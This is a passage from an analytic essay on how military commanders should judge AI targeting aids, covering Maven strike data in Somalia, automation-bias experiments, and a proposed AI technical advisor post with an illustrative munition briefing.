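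A commander should therefore ask how many known outdated records the new function detects. Testers could measure this with a copy of the database that contains old entries for schools, clinics and factories whose current use they have confirmed. The published accounts do not include this figure.

### Maven's early use in Somalia

Airwars has tried to look at more than single cases. In November 2026, Shabibi compared American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's algorithms reportedly arrived at Baledogle Airbase. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years before and the two years after that date. The last row of the table is derived from the first two.

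| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were about 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, but even that rise is uncertain. The comparison is between about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly a quarter of the time.

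Other changes at about the same time could each have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, with or without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened earlier rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

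It is also not known which strikes Maven assisted. It may have played no part in some of the 153, since special operators in Somalia reportedly disconnected the first algorithms. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and Katrina Manson writes that mistakes carried less operational risk there. If the military tried the software in Somalia partly for that reason, the conditions that made the country convenient for trials may also have made strikes there more dangerous for civilians.

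According to Manson's book, the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. But those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

The comparison can't show whether Maven caused or prevented any deaths. The same objections would apply if deaths had fallen and the Pentagon had credited the software. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but that claim would need the same evidence as a claim that Maven caused deaths. A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, all under the same rules. Researchers would need a record of what the software contributed to each strike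 and a careful investigation of who died.

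## How much must the commander know personally?

Before both the loss of the Tornado and the strike on the school in Minab, someone knew a fact that might have prevented the deaths, but the people making the decision did not. An armed force could respond by teaching commanders more, or by making sure that staffs tell commanders what they know. Writers on military AI disagree about which is enough, and some think neither is enough for certain systems.

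### Knowing what the system does and where it works

On the least demanding view, a commander needs to know only what a system does and where it is reliable, as with any other weapon. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as the natural next step in a line of targeting improvements that began with experiments in the 1930s and 1940s. If that is right, a commander needs no more explanation of a trained model than of a missile's guidance system.

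Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, compares AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, to subordinates. A commander can't directly observe how a lieutenant or an agent thinks, but can check which tasks the lieutenant has passed. Nichols wants commanders to judge agents by the same kind of record, though an agent's has to be more detailed. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. People who can do a harder task can usually do an easier one, but an officer who assumed the same of a model could be badly wrong.

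In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that commanders could learn how a system behaves by working with it in simulations, trials and exercises. In simulation, engineers would slow down a fast system so that people could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea drone, so that people stayed alert. Commanders would then set out in advance, with expert help, what the system may do. Devitt calls this document an "advance control directive", after the directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they later can't decide. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this.

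A commander who doesn't know why a model works needs recent, local evidence that it is reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could do so responsibly because every tablet contained the same molecule and a great many patients had already taken it. Missiles are similar, since their behaviour is stable and engineers have measured it. But a trained model may change overnight with an update, and an enemy can learn to fool it. Models are more like antibiotics, which bacteria become resistant to. Hospitals keep testing the bacteria in their area, and doctors choose a drug based on recent local results.

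### Knowing why it produced an output

Reliability figures describe many cases, but a commander often has to decide about one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that people who can't tell how software produced an output can't question it, and end up applying the law to a picture of the situation they can't test. It calls on states to require explainability in all such systems. Lavender shows why an explanation can matter, because analysts who know that a man's rating depends on a phone can ask who is carrying the phone now.

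Software can also determine what a commander considers. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines an AI highlighting a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The commander can accept or reject that building, but can't tell what the software left out without knowing how it made the choice.

The case for giving commanders the software's reasons is stronger when it produces plans or predictions. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, thinks reliability is a fine standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. Nobody can check a prediction of the enemy's intentions in advance, and even the outcome may not settle whether the advice was good, since the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a coincidence in the data can succeed. Without an error rate, a commander has to weigh the software's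 reasoning.

An explanation of why a system produced an output can describe either the evidence behind it or the model's calculation. A commander could use a list of the evidence, such as a radar track, an intercepted call and the date of each image, and ordinary software can often supply one. An account of the calculation, with its millions of values, would be useless to a commander. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE warns that incidents may also be harder to investigate without understandable explanations.

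But a convincing reason can't replace a test. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound, but in 1989 a large American trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. Similarly, software might label a vehicle a "launcher" and highlight the long shape on its back as the reason. An operator may find that reassuring, even though a load of logs has the same shape.

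### Leaving the knowledge with the staff

Commanders already depend on much knowledge they don't have themselves. They can't translate intercepted calls, but they can question the person who did. Pfaff extends this to AI by treating thinking in a combat unit as spread across people, tools and their surroundings. As software takes over sorting data and spotting anomalies, soldiers spend more time interpreting and challenging its output. The commander must then decide which functions to delegate and which judgments to keep.

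This fits how headquarters work, but it fails if nobody asks the right question, as happened with Patriot's engineers and the air planners. A commander who believes that a score of 0.94 must mean 94 per cent will never ask whether anyone has checked.

*Trusting AI* (Pfaff, 2023) says that the military can't leave AI to a few specialists, and that almost everyone will need some understanding of AI and data. *AI for Military Decision Making* (CSET, 2026) proposes appointing responsible AI officers who would spread this knowledge in their units. Specialists can therefore hold most of the knowledge, as long as the commander knows enough to notice when an answer is missing.

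### Not using some systems at all

Human Rights Watch also wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet several conditions, including explainability and meaningful human control. Its briefing is about decision-support software, and Human Rights Watch seeks a separate treaty on autonomous weapons.

The briefing attributes opacity partly to technical causes and partly to secrecy, missing documentation, and a lack of training or time. A ministry could remedy many of these, for instance by making a company hand over its test reports. This weakens the argument that a commander can never understand the system well enough. But an officer who receives the software without those reports may still have to decide right away whether to use it.

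The argument is strongest where nobody can test the output. An article in War on the Rocks asks how leaders could justifiably trust AI strategists, which it calls "alien oracles", when the most creative ones may also be the hardest to understand. Testers can show a vehicle detector hundreds of vehicles, but they can't try out a strategic plan in hundreds of similar wars. Software that rates people as suspected militants falls somewhere in between, because analysts can investigate a sample of those people but may never learn whether some of them are militants.

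Medical regulators also generally refuse to approve a new drug without adequate trials, however good the theory behind it, but they don't reject every drug whose mechanism is unknown. A moratorium on all AI in targeting would stop even a vehicle detector with an excellent record in the planned conditions, and the alternative might be a tired analyst or unguided artillery. Refusal is easier to defend for a particular use in which the staff can neither measure the errors nor confirm the target some other way.

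### Does knowing about AI help people use it?

All of these views assume that what people know affects what they do with a system's output. People can err by accepting too much of that output (automation bias) or by rejecting advice that is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). It isn't always clear which error occurred. Crootof blames automation bias for the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that identification.

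*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from a few features of its shape. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

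The researchers estimated how often people changed their answers after AI advice, depending on their background in AI:

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

In the raw data, people with a moderate background, close to the average, were the easiest to persuade. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

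That may be right, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help. Among those who had done badly in practice, people with more AI background used the advice better. The share of changes that corrected an error, instead of introducing one, rose with background from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, so there is little evidence about real experts. The researchers also measured people's background instead of training them, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the pattern.

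### Experiments with military participants

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

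The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians, but AI background didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. Either the cadets' training or the kind of person who gets into West Point could explain the result. The analysis tested for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so it could have missed a peak in the middle like the one in the earlier study. The cadets were also volunteers, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did.

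Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the AI or analyst as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) rather than still being tested (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to civilians. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but the "extensively tested" advice in this experiment was no more likely to be right, so an officer who hears that description still needs to ask what the tests found.

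Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and interpret this as algorithm aversion. The number of trials makes that interpretation doubtful. Cadets received AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The analysis includes 516 trials, close to that total, so it seems to count cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it.

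In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that AI labels, whether correct or incorrect, had no statistically significant effect on decisions to fire. In 2024, 81 Australian trainee officers each watched 12 short clips and decided whether to fire a remotely controlled gun at a person near friendly soldiers. Some clips had labels like those of detection software, and others had none. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Participants could also see for themselves what the person was carrying, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. If that warning kept incorrect labels from misleading them, it would be a very easy safeguard to adopt, but there was no unwarned group for comparison.

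The largest military study so far is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a close replica of a real targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). More detailed information removed this gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

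This result seems to conflict with the account of the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, but both could be accurate, since a participant in an experiment isn't under pressure to produce more targets. The comparison shows only that participants trusted software less than they trusted human analysts, and they may have trusted both too much. Closing that gap doesn't prove that the extra information improved their decisions, because it could make people more willing to approve bad recommendations as well as good ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

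People can also become careless when a system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a detector makes ten errors in 100 marks and its reviewers catch eight of them. Engineers then improve it until it makes only two errors in 100 marks, and the reviewers, who now rarely see an error, stop checking. Two errors still get through, the same number as before the improvement.

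A little knowledge plausibly produces overconfidence, but nobody has shown this for commanders. The best evidence comes from a survey in which civilians identified aircraft. None of these experiments taught some participants a system's known weaknesses and then checked whether they caught more of its errors than the others did. A unit could easily try this by telling half its reviewers about the logging trucks and then showing them all the same marks.

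### What officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest (about one and a quarter points on the five-point scale the officers used). Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared human and machine control, and maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision.

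Speaking of strike systems with no human to hold accountable, one officer said, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." Precision and accuracy are different measures. An officer who asked for one and got the other could approve a system that was usually wrong about its targets, like the vehicle detector in the earlier example.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) surveyed nearly 100 senior officers, a sample that doesn't represent the US military as a whole. A second survey covered nearly 500 cadets in officer training at universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. Their inexperience or their age may explain the difference. Both surveys measured what people say they would trust, so they can't show whether that trust would be justified or whether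 more knowledge would improve it.

### A three-level division of knowledge

The following division draws on these arguments and experiments and is not an official standard. The example questions are about a vehicle that a model has labelled "launcher" with a confidence score of 0.94.

| Level | What it includes | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| The commander must know it unaided | What the system may attack or propose, where there is test evidence, its worst known mistakes, how to stop it | Does 0.94 mean a 94 per cent chance that this is a launcher? |
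| The commander must be able to ask | Error rates for this place, season and software version, how many trials they rest on, what has changed since | Of the vehicles that scored about 0.94 in woods like these, how many did testers check, and how many were launchers? |
| Specialists can keep it | How engineers built, trained and corrected the model | By how much should engineers scale down the raw values so that the scores match the results? |

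The commander should know without help that a score isn't automatically a probability. Commanders should know something personally if they may need it when there is no time to call anyone, or if they need it to realise that there is something to ask.

Error rates change with the place and the software version, so memorising them would be pointless. But the commander must be able to recognise a proper answer about them, such as "Testers checked 48 objects last month with our current version, and 36 were launchers." It isn't enough to hear that the system is accredited or that its maker says it's well calibrated.

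The commander doesn't need to know how specialists correct the scores, but must hear about any change that affects what the system attacks or misses. Suppose engineers divide every raw value by 2.5, as in the earlier example of calibration, but leave the munition's threshold at 0.8. A detection now needs a raw value of about 3.5 to score 0.8. Before the change, that raw value would have scored 0.97, so the munition will now ignore every launcher that used to score between 0.8 and 0.97.

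A plan or prediction produced by software may have no error rate. The commander then has to ask what assumptions it depends on, for example that a bridge is intact or that the enemy will defend a town, and which of them the staff have checked.

If the staff can't answer the commander's questions about a detector, analysts can still use its marks to decide where to look. An autonomous weapon can't be used in this limited way after launch, so the commander should not use one in that setting until someone can answer the questions about it.

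## What would a technical advisor do, and who could fill the post?

A commander who asks how many logging trucks the testers included in their tests needs someone at headquarters who can find out. In April 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, suggested creating a post for such a person.

### The AI advocate

Work called the post an artificial intelligence advocate and compared it to the staff judge advocate, the military lawyer on a commander's staff. *Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle* (USNI News, 2021) reports that the advocate would explain the implications of a commander's decisions, which could include choosing targets, and raise concerns about humanitarian law and harm to civilians. Work said commanders "don't have to be experts" in every aspect of AI, and he didn't want to overload military education with more required courses.

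Work had been vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. In a January 2021 draft of its final report, the commission recommended an "AI Operational Advocate" on the staff of every combatant command. This officer, an expert in AI systems, would advise the commander and staff on what those systems can and can't do, and point out inappropriate uses.

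The draft would have created 11 posts, all in headquarters far above the brigade that chooses a munition's search area. Work, in contrast, compared the advocate with lawyers "at all levels of command" during the war on terror. His version would be more useful to an officer planning next week's flights, but it would require far more people. His version also gives the advocate some of the lawyer's duties. An AI expert can estimate how many logging trucks a munition will mistake for launchers, but it is the legal advisor's job to judge whether an attack is lawful despite that risk.

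"Technical advisor" describes the job better than "advocate," because an advocate for AI sounds like someone who wants the commander to use it.

Neither Work nor the commission's draft offered evidence that such an officer would improve decisions. They relied on the comparison with lawyers, whom American commanders already have at several levels, according to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The comparison is reasonable, but an advisor's knowledge of a particular model may be out of date after the next software update, whereas a lawyer can use the same training for decades because the law of armed conflict changes slowly.

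The commission also recommended an AI delivery team for each combatant command, and Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) confirms that the recommendation reached the final report. AFCEA's *Specialized Teams Could Lift Combatant Commands' Use of AI* describes teams of data scientists, testers, software engineers and product managers who would find, adapt and field AI applications. Smaller teams would work beside fighting units and look for "quick wins". Team members would have many of the skills an advisor needs, but a team whose success depends on quick wins has little reason to tell a commander not to use a weapon.

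US Central Command hired its first AI adviser, Andrew Moore, a former director of Google Cloud AI, in April 2023, according to *Pentagon moving to ensure human control* (2023), a news article reposted on the blog The Patriot Factor. One expert at the top of a command that covers the whole Middle East can shape what it buys and how its staff think about AI, but can't check how every munition performs in every type of terrain.

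In 2025, CSET proposed putting a responsible AI officer in each unit, which comes closer to Work's idea. CSET also wants units to share performance data with data scientists and operations analysts, whom these officers could then consult.

### From the test report to the error report

Suppose a brigade will start using the launcher-hunting munition over a forest in ten days. The advisor would first get the test evidence from the programme office, including the results for each kind of terrain and weather, the number of trials behind each result, any trials the testers left out, the software version, and a list of what the model mistook for what.

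The advisor's second job is to compare this evidence with the plan, which means visiting several offices. The intelligence staff know where the launchers probably are, the air planners know how high the munition will fly, and the officers who deal with local authorities know when the logging trucks run. In 2003, nobody took Patriot's rule for recognising missiles to the people who planned the Tornado's route.

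CNA (2021), the research organisation that runs the US Navy's analysis centre, used documents for and against autonomy in weapons to compile a list of questions that commanders can ask to assess the risks of a planned use. Such a list helps tired staff remember to ask about conditions such as snow, but someone still has to find the answers.

If the comparison reveals a gap in the testing, the advisor can try to fill it before the operation. Here the testers never tried the system on logging trucks, so the advisor asks the brigade to fly the camera and software over local roads without a warhead.

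Next, the advisor recommends settings and stop conditions. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argues that users must ultimately decide how much confidence in the machine is enough in the circumstances. An advisor can estimate how much confidence the evidence supports, but the commander still decides whether that is enough, as with the threshold.

The advisor then briefs the commander and, during the operation, watches for signs that the munition is performing worse than expected. Looking at the operators' screens is not enough for this, so the advisor might pick 20 marks each evening and ask a drone crew or a patrol what the marked objects really were.

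The advisor's last job is to record errors and report them to the developer. Each record should include the image, the score, the threshold, the software version, the height and the weather, as well as what the object turned out to be and how the unit knows, because an engineer can do very little with a report that says only "It marked a truck." The advisor should also count the vehicles that the munition correctly left alone, so that the unit can compare the error rate with the rate in trials. If the munition marked 12 logging trucks in a week when 80 drove past, its error rate was 15%, the same as in a trial where it marked 3 of 20. If only 24 drove past, the rate was 50%, and something has gone wrong.

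The post may be too much work for one person. If checking a new software version against the planned use takes three working days, a headquarters with eight AI-enabled systems, each updated monthly, would need 24 working days a month for this task alone.

### A one-page briefing

For the munition in the forest, the advisor might give the commander this page. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Briefing |
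|---|---|
| Intended use | Find and attack mobile rocket launchers in the northern forest by day, 10 to 14 November. The intelligence staff expect about 10 launchers and 200 civilian vehicles, 40 of them logging trucks. |
| Evidence | In summer range tests at up to 1,000 metres, the munition found 95% of launchers in the open (400 trials) and 70% at the forest edge (60 trials). Last week the brigade flew the current software over local roads at 1,000 metres. It marked 3 of 20 logging trucks as launchers, and none of 40 cars, buses and tractors. |
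| Gaps | Nobody has tested it in snow, above 1,000 metres or on launchers under nets. The camera's software has changed since the range tests. |
| Likely errors | Over the whole forest, expect it to find 7 to 9 launchers and wrongly mark about 6 logging trucks. If it stays 500 metres from the roads, expect 5 to 7 launchers and about 1 truck. |
| Settings | Threshold 0.8, as in the tests. Height 1,000 metres. No search within 500 metres of a road. One hour per flight. An operator watches each marked vehicle for at least two minutes before approving an attack. If the link fails, the munition flies to the empty quarry and destroys itself. |
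| Stop conditions | Snow on the ground, an attack on any civilian vehicle, a new software version, loss of the means to cancel an attack, or more than 3 false marks in total. |
| Remaining doubt | The launcher figures come from summer trials on other terrain and may be too high. The brigade has flown over only 20 logging trucks, so the true rate of false marks on them could be as high as 34%. Nobody knows how the munition reacts to the enemy's newest decoys. |

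The estimate of 7 to 9 launchers comes from the recall of 69 to 89 per cent calculated earlier for the planned use. The intelligence staff think that 8 of the 10 launchers will be more than 500 metres from a road, but only 5 of the logging trucks and 15 of the other civilian vehicles will be. Multiplying 5 trucks by 15 per cent gives about one false mark.

After reading the page, the commander still has to weigh two trade-offs. Keeping the munition away from the roads prevents about five false marks but probably leaves two more launchers undetected. Flying at 1,000 metres instead of 2,000 keeps it within the tested range, but the enemy's air defences will shoot down more munitions.

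An alert commander would also ask about the 160 cars, buses and tractors. The munition marked none of the 40 it encountered, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 7 per cent. At that rate, it would wrongly mark about 11 of the 160 over the whole forest but only one if it stayed away from the roads, which is another good reason to accept the limit.

An advisor who has no time for the whole page could say that the munition, if kept away from the roads, should find about six of the eight launchers there and wrongly mark one truck, and that it shouldn't fly over snow. This would be more useful than "it is 90 per cent accurate", which would give the commander no reason to change the height or avoid the roads. The munition did find 92 per cent of the launchers in the range tests, but that figure is recall, comes mostly from open ground in summer, and doesn't cover logging trucks.

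Users will often ask for something simpler. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) cites a 2003 American study of military planning software in which users kept asking for "one simple way" to enter information and avoided the more flexible method available. The advisor has to give a short answer that still includes whatever affects the decision.

A good answer also includes what the advisor doesn't know and what it would take to find out. If the brigade spent another two days flying over 40 more logging trucks and the munition again marked 15 per cent of them, the upper limit would fall from 34 to about 25 per cent. The commander might decide that this isn't worth two days.

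### The documents behind the page

Most of that page depends on documents other people write. The test report gives the results and the test conditions. The weapons review may limit where forces can use the munition, and release notes describe what engineers changed in each software version. The operators' manual explains what happens when the link fails, though the advisor should ask an operator whether that is what happens in practice.

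A model card summarizes much of this information in a few pages. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the format in 2018 and wanted it to include separate results for different groups and conditions. Commercial developers publish these cards voluntarily and decide what to include.

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called on Congress to require suppliers to provide a defence version of a model card before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would describe the training data and its known gaps, the conditions in which testers had validated the model, the conditions in which it was likely to perform worse, and the failures testers had found. It would also list uses for which the system is not certified.

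The list of excluded uses would probably help an advisor most. If the munition's card excluded use over snow or at heights above 1,000 metres, the advisor wouldn't have to infer those limits from a long test report. The advisor could also object more easily to a plan that ignored them, because anyone who wanted to fly over snow would have to explain why the card was wrong.

ARI gives the example of Maven, whose computer-vision models were trained mainly on footage of Afghanistan before the Americans needed them in Ukraine. Staff could have noticed the mismatch earlier if they had had a card listing where the training images came from, though they would still have had to collect new images.

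A card can be out of date. If the supplier wrote it before the contract, engineers may have retrained the model several times by the time a brigade gets the weapon. A supplier also has an incentive to describe gaps vaguely. "Performance may vary in adverse conditions" is true of every camera, so an advisor learns nothing from it. Someone outside the company needs to check the card, and each new version of the model needs a new card.

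ARI wants the card to give programme managers, operators and Congress a common understanding of the system. Commanders aren't on that list, but they could use the card if an advisor combined it with local information. Even an honestly written card can't include, for example, the number of launchers and logging trucks in a particular forest.

### When the evidence is secret or the supplier won't share it

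An advisor who asks for test results may not get them. The results may be classified above the advisor's clearance or belong to an ally, or a company may treat its data as a trade secret. Sometimes the company that sold the system doesn't have the results, because another firm made part of it. ARI cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's language model Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran. An advisor with a question about that model's errors might have to ask Palantir, Anthropic and the Pentagon office that manages Maven.

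Much of what an advisor needs isn't very sensitive commercially. Knowing how many logging trucks were in a test and how many the munition marked would not help a competitor copy the model. So the advisor can often get further by asking for counts than by asking for training data or software code. Error rates are more sensitive militarily, because they would show an enemy what the munition misses. An advisor with the right clearance can read the secret report and give the commander only the conclusions.

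If the supplier still refuses, the unit can test the weapon from the outside, as the brigade did on the forest roads. Sixty vehicles were enough to discover the problem with logging trucks, but would not be enough to find a fault that appears once in a thousand vehicles or one that someone has deliberately hidden in the model.

If there is no evidence and no time for a trial, the advisor should write "untested" on the page and recommend a narrower use, such as helping analysts decide where to look. If the advisor gave suppliers the benefit of the doubt, those with bad test results could easily hide them.

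The data is much easier to get before the government signs the contract than afterwards. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend purchasing standards for the reliability of decision-support software and for how easily staff can monitor it. Such a standard could require the supplier to hand over test results and keep logs in a form the unit can read. Without one, an advisor at a brigade headquarters has very little leverage over a large company.

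### Who could do the job?

The best machine-learning engineer may not be the best advisor. The arithmetic on the one-page briefing is fairly simple, and an advisor could do most of it without having trained a neural network. The harder tasks are noticing that logging trucks matter, getting the evidence from a reluctant programme office, and explaining the result to a busy general.

| Possible advisors | How they enter | Does the published role include advising on weapons use? |
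|---|---|---|
| US Army 49B AI officers | Serving officers transfer and get graduate-level training | Not explicitly |
| US Army Robotics Technicians | Army specialists whose job includes training in AI | Not explicitly |
| Operations analysts | Usually a degree in a quantitative subject, then military or civilian service | In some posts |
| Civilian scientists | Government hiring and a security clearance | It depends on the post |
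| Supplier engineers | A company hires them and a contract sets their duties | Usually to build or support the system |

The Army created a specialty for AI and machine learning, called 49B, on 31 October 2025. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports that officers with at least a few years of service could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026. The Army planned to reclassify those it chose by 1 October 2026 and expected them to complete the transition by the following year, so the first group is still new to the job. It was unclear how many officers the Army wanted.

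The U.S. Army favors applicants with strong technical or academic backgrounds for the career path described in *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). It promises these officers graduate-level training and practical experience in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, which should be more than enough to read a test report critically. But their main task is to put AI to work across the Army, including in logistics and robotics. The announcement mentions helping commanders make "faster, more informed decisions", which could cover advice on weapons, but it doesn't mention telling a commander when not to use one.

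A 49B officer could still do this well if the orders for the post included it. But the Army created the specialty to speed up the adoption of AI, and an officer whose promotion depends on getting systems into use may hesitate to advise against deploying one.

Robotics Technicians would be closer to the weapons. The Army established this specialty in 2025 to give brigades and special forces groups an expert in robotics and autonomous systems, and the job includes AI training and education. The Army intends it for warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Warrant officers often stay in one field for most of their careers, which is an advantage when other staff move every two or three years. A technician would probably know at once that a dirty lens was causing false marks, but might need help to work out whether 3 marks on 20 trucks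 happened by chance.

Operations analysts have the opposite strengths. They use data to study how well weapons and tactics work, and have done so inside military headquarters since the Second World War. After the German counterattack at Mortain in August 1944, Allied pilots claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 250 tanks. British analysts searched the battlefield, found fewer than 50 abandoned or wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns, and concluded that air weapons had hit about nine of them. The Germans may have towed some damaged tanks away, but that can't explain most of the difference. An advisor would need the same persistence to find out what an AI system actually hit.

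The US Army already has officers who specialise in operations research, in the same career field as the new AI officers. CNA has long sent civilian analysts to work with Navy and Marine Corps commands. Many of these officers and analysts would need a course on how trained models fail, but they already know how to judge a small sample and check whether an average hides poor results. For the briefing on the munition, those skills may matter more than knowing how to build the model.

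Civilian scientists could bring deeper expertise, as Andrew Moore did at Central Command, but governments find them hard to recruit. Work told the 2021 forum that young people with digital skills could wait months for a government job and even longer for a security clearance, then end up in posts that didn't use those skills. The federal personnel office had no way to classify an applicant who could code but had no degree. Jose-Marie Griffiths, another member of the commission, said the government didn't know which of its own employees had the skills. Some people who could serve as advisors may therefore already be in the military, working in other jobs.

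Other countries have posts that could be adapted. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory sent civilian scientists and analysts to military headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they answered commanders' technical questions. Advising on an AI-enabled weapon would be a natural extension of that work. British defence organisations also have Responsible AI Senior Officers, but these oversee AI across a whole organisation and don't work alongside a commander in the field. France created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024, mainly to develop AI for its forces. Like the American delivery teams, it could train or lend advisors, but they would sometimes have to assess its own products.

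### Conflicts of interest

Supplier engineers usually know the most about a model, and they can sometimes fix it on the spot. The commission's draft describes "tactical data teams" of three to six people who build AI tools for real problems in the field. Striveworks, a small company, ran the teams under contract for Army commands and supported operations in the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific. The commission found that when technologists worked beside users, contractors understood problems much faster and users were more willing to adopt the result.

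But the engineer's employer earns money if the brigade keeps using the system, which can distort even an honest engineer's advice. The engineer may believe that the next update will fix the problem with logging trucks, and recommend flying in the meantime. They may also be unable to compare the munition fairly with a competitor's, or with artillery.

Pressure can also come from the other direction. Müller and colleagues write about "integrators", the people who connect an AI system's developers with its users. They warn that integrators may keep quiet about problems because powerful users can overrule them, or fire those who work as external consultants. The article is about decisions to go to war and is based on argument, not on a study of headquarters, but the risk seems just as real for a contractor who tells a general that the new munition can't fly this week. Müller and colleagues recommend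 training specific to the role, regular discussions with users, and contracts that reflect the role's importance, since these are not junior technical jobs.

A company's employee still has a conflict of interest after joining the military. In June 2025 the Army commissioned several technology executives, including some from Meta and Palantir, as lieutenant colonels in the reserves to serve as "senior advisors". US law generally bars officials, including reserve officers on duty, from taking part in government matters that affect their employer's finances, so a Palantir executive probably could not advise on buying or expanding Maven. Even if the law allowed the executive to advise on how to use Maven, a commander would have good reason to want a second opinion.

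Government employees have conflicts of interest too. Staff in a programme office want their weapon to succeed, and a 49B officer who helped to build a model may be slow to see its faults. These conflicts are milder than a supplier's because no company profits from the advice, but an advisor should not be the only person to judge a system he or she helped to develop.

A headquarters can use the supplier's knowledge without relying on the supplier's judgment. The supplier's engineer could explain how the model works, provide the test data and repair faults, while an advisor on the government's payroll writes the briefing and recommends whether to fly. The briefing should show who produced each figure. In the forest example, the brigade itself counted the three logging trucks, but the 95 per cent figure for launchers in the open came from the range tests, and the commander should know whether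 the supplier ran them.

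## How could legal, policy and technical advice be organised?
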